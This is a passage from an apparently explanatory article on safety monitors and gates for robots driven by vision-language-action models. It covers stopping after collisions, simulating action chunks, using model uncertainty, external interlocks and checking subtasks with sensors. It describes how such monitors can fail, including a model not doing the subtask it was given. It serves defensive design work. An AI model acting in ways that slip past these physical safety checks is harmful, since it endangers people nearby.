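A simpler rule would keep the car stationary after any collision until a person clears it to move. SafeGate's monitor works this way. This rule would have prevented the dragging, but it would also strand a car on a railway crossing or leave a robot holding a hot pan. Recovery manoeuvres therefore need the same checks as any other plan, based on what the sensors detect after the accident.

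### When the model has no explicit plan

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that with such a model their decision gate has no plan to screen, so the action gate becomes the main protection. The action gate can keep the arm away from obstacles, but it does little to stop actions that are dangerous because of their meaning. They also warn that commands that each look reasonable can gradually use up the arm's clearance or push it towards its joint limits.

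Some checks can still run before the robot moves. A separate model can judge the instruction against an image of the scene, as EMBGuard does for single actions. Many of these models also output a series of future commands at once, which Li and colleagues call an action chunk. Software can simulate the chunk and reject it if the predicted path comes too close to someone. But a chunk of 50 commands at 50 per second covers only one second, so this check wouldn't detect that the robot is about to carry a pan across a crowded room. Longer chunks give more warning, but the robot then acts on older images.

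The model's uncertainty can provide another signal. Some models assign a probability to each possible command before choosing one. If the robot has to pick up a red cup beside a glass vase and the probabilities are spread over several commands, the model may be uncertain which object to grasp. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest finding what in the image causes the uncertainty and having the robot slow down and keep more distance there. In other cases of high uncertainty, the robot could pull its arm back. These are proposals, and they don't help when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong command. Models that calculate commands directly as numbers don't supply such probabilities, so they need another measure of uncertainty.

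Engineers can also place a guard outside the model. For example, a stove could stay off until a sensor confirms that the pot contains water, regardless of the model's plan. This is the physical counterpart of the guard on `issue_refund`.

Finally, a separate planner can give the model one subtask at a time, as Hi Robot does, so that software can check each subtask before the model receives it. But the model may not do what the subtask describes, as the SafeStage tests showed. The software therefore has to use sensors to confirm the result of each subtask before it releases the next, and a motion filter has to check the robot's movements during each subtask.
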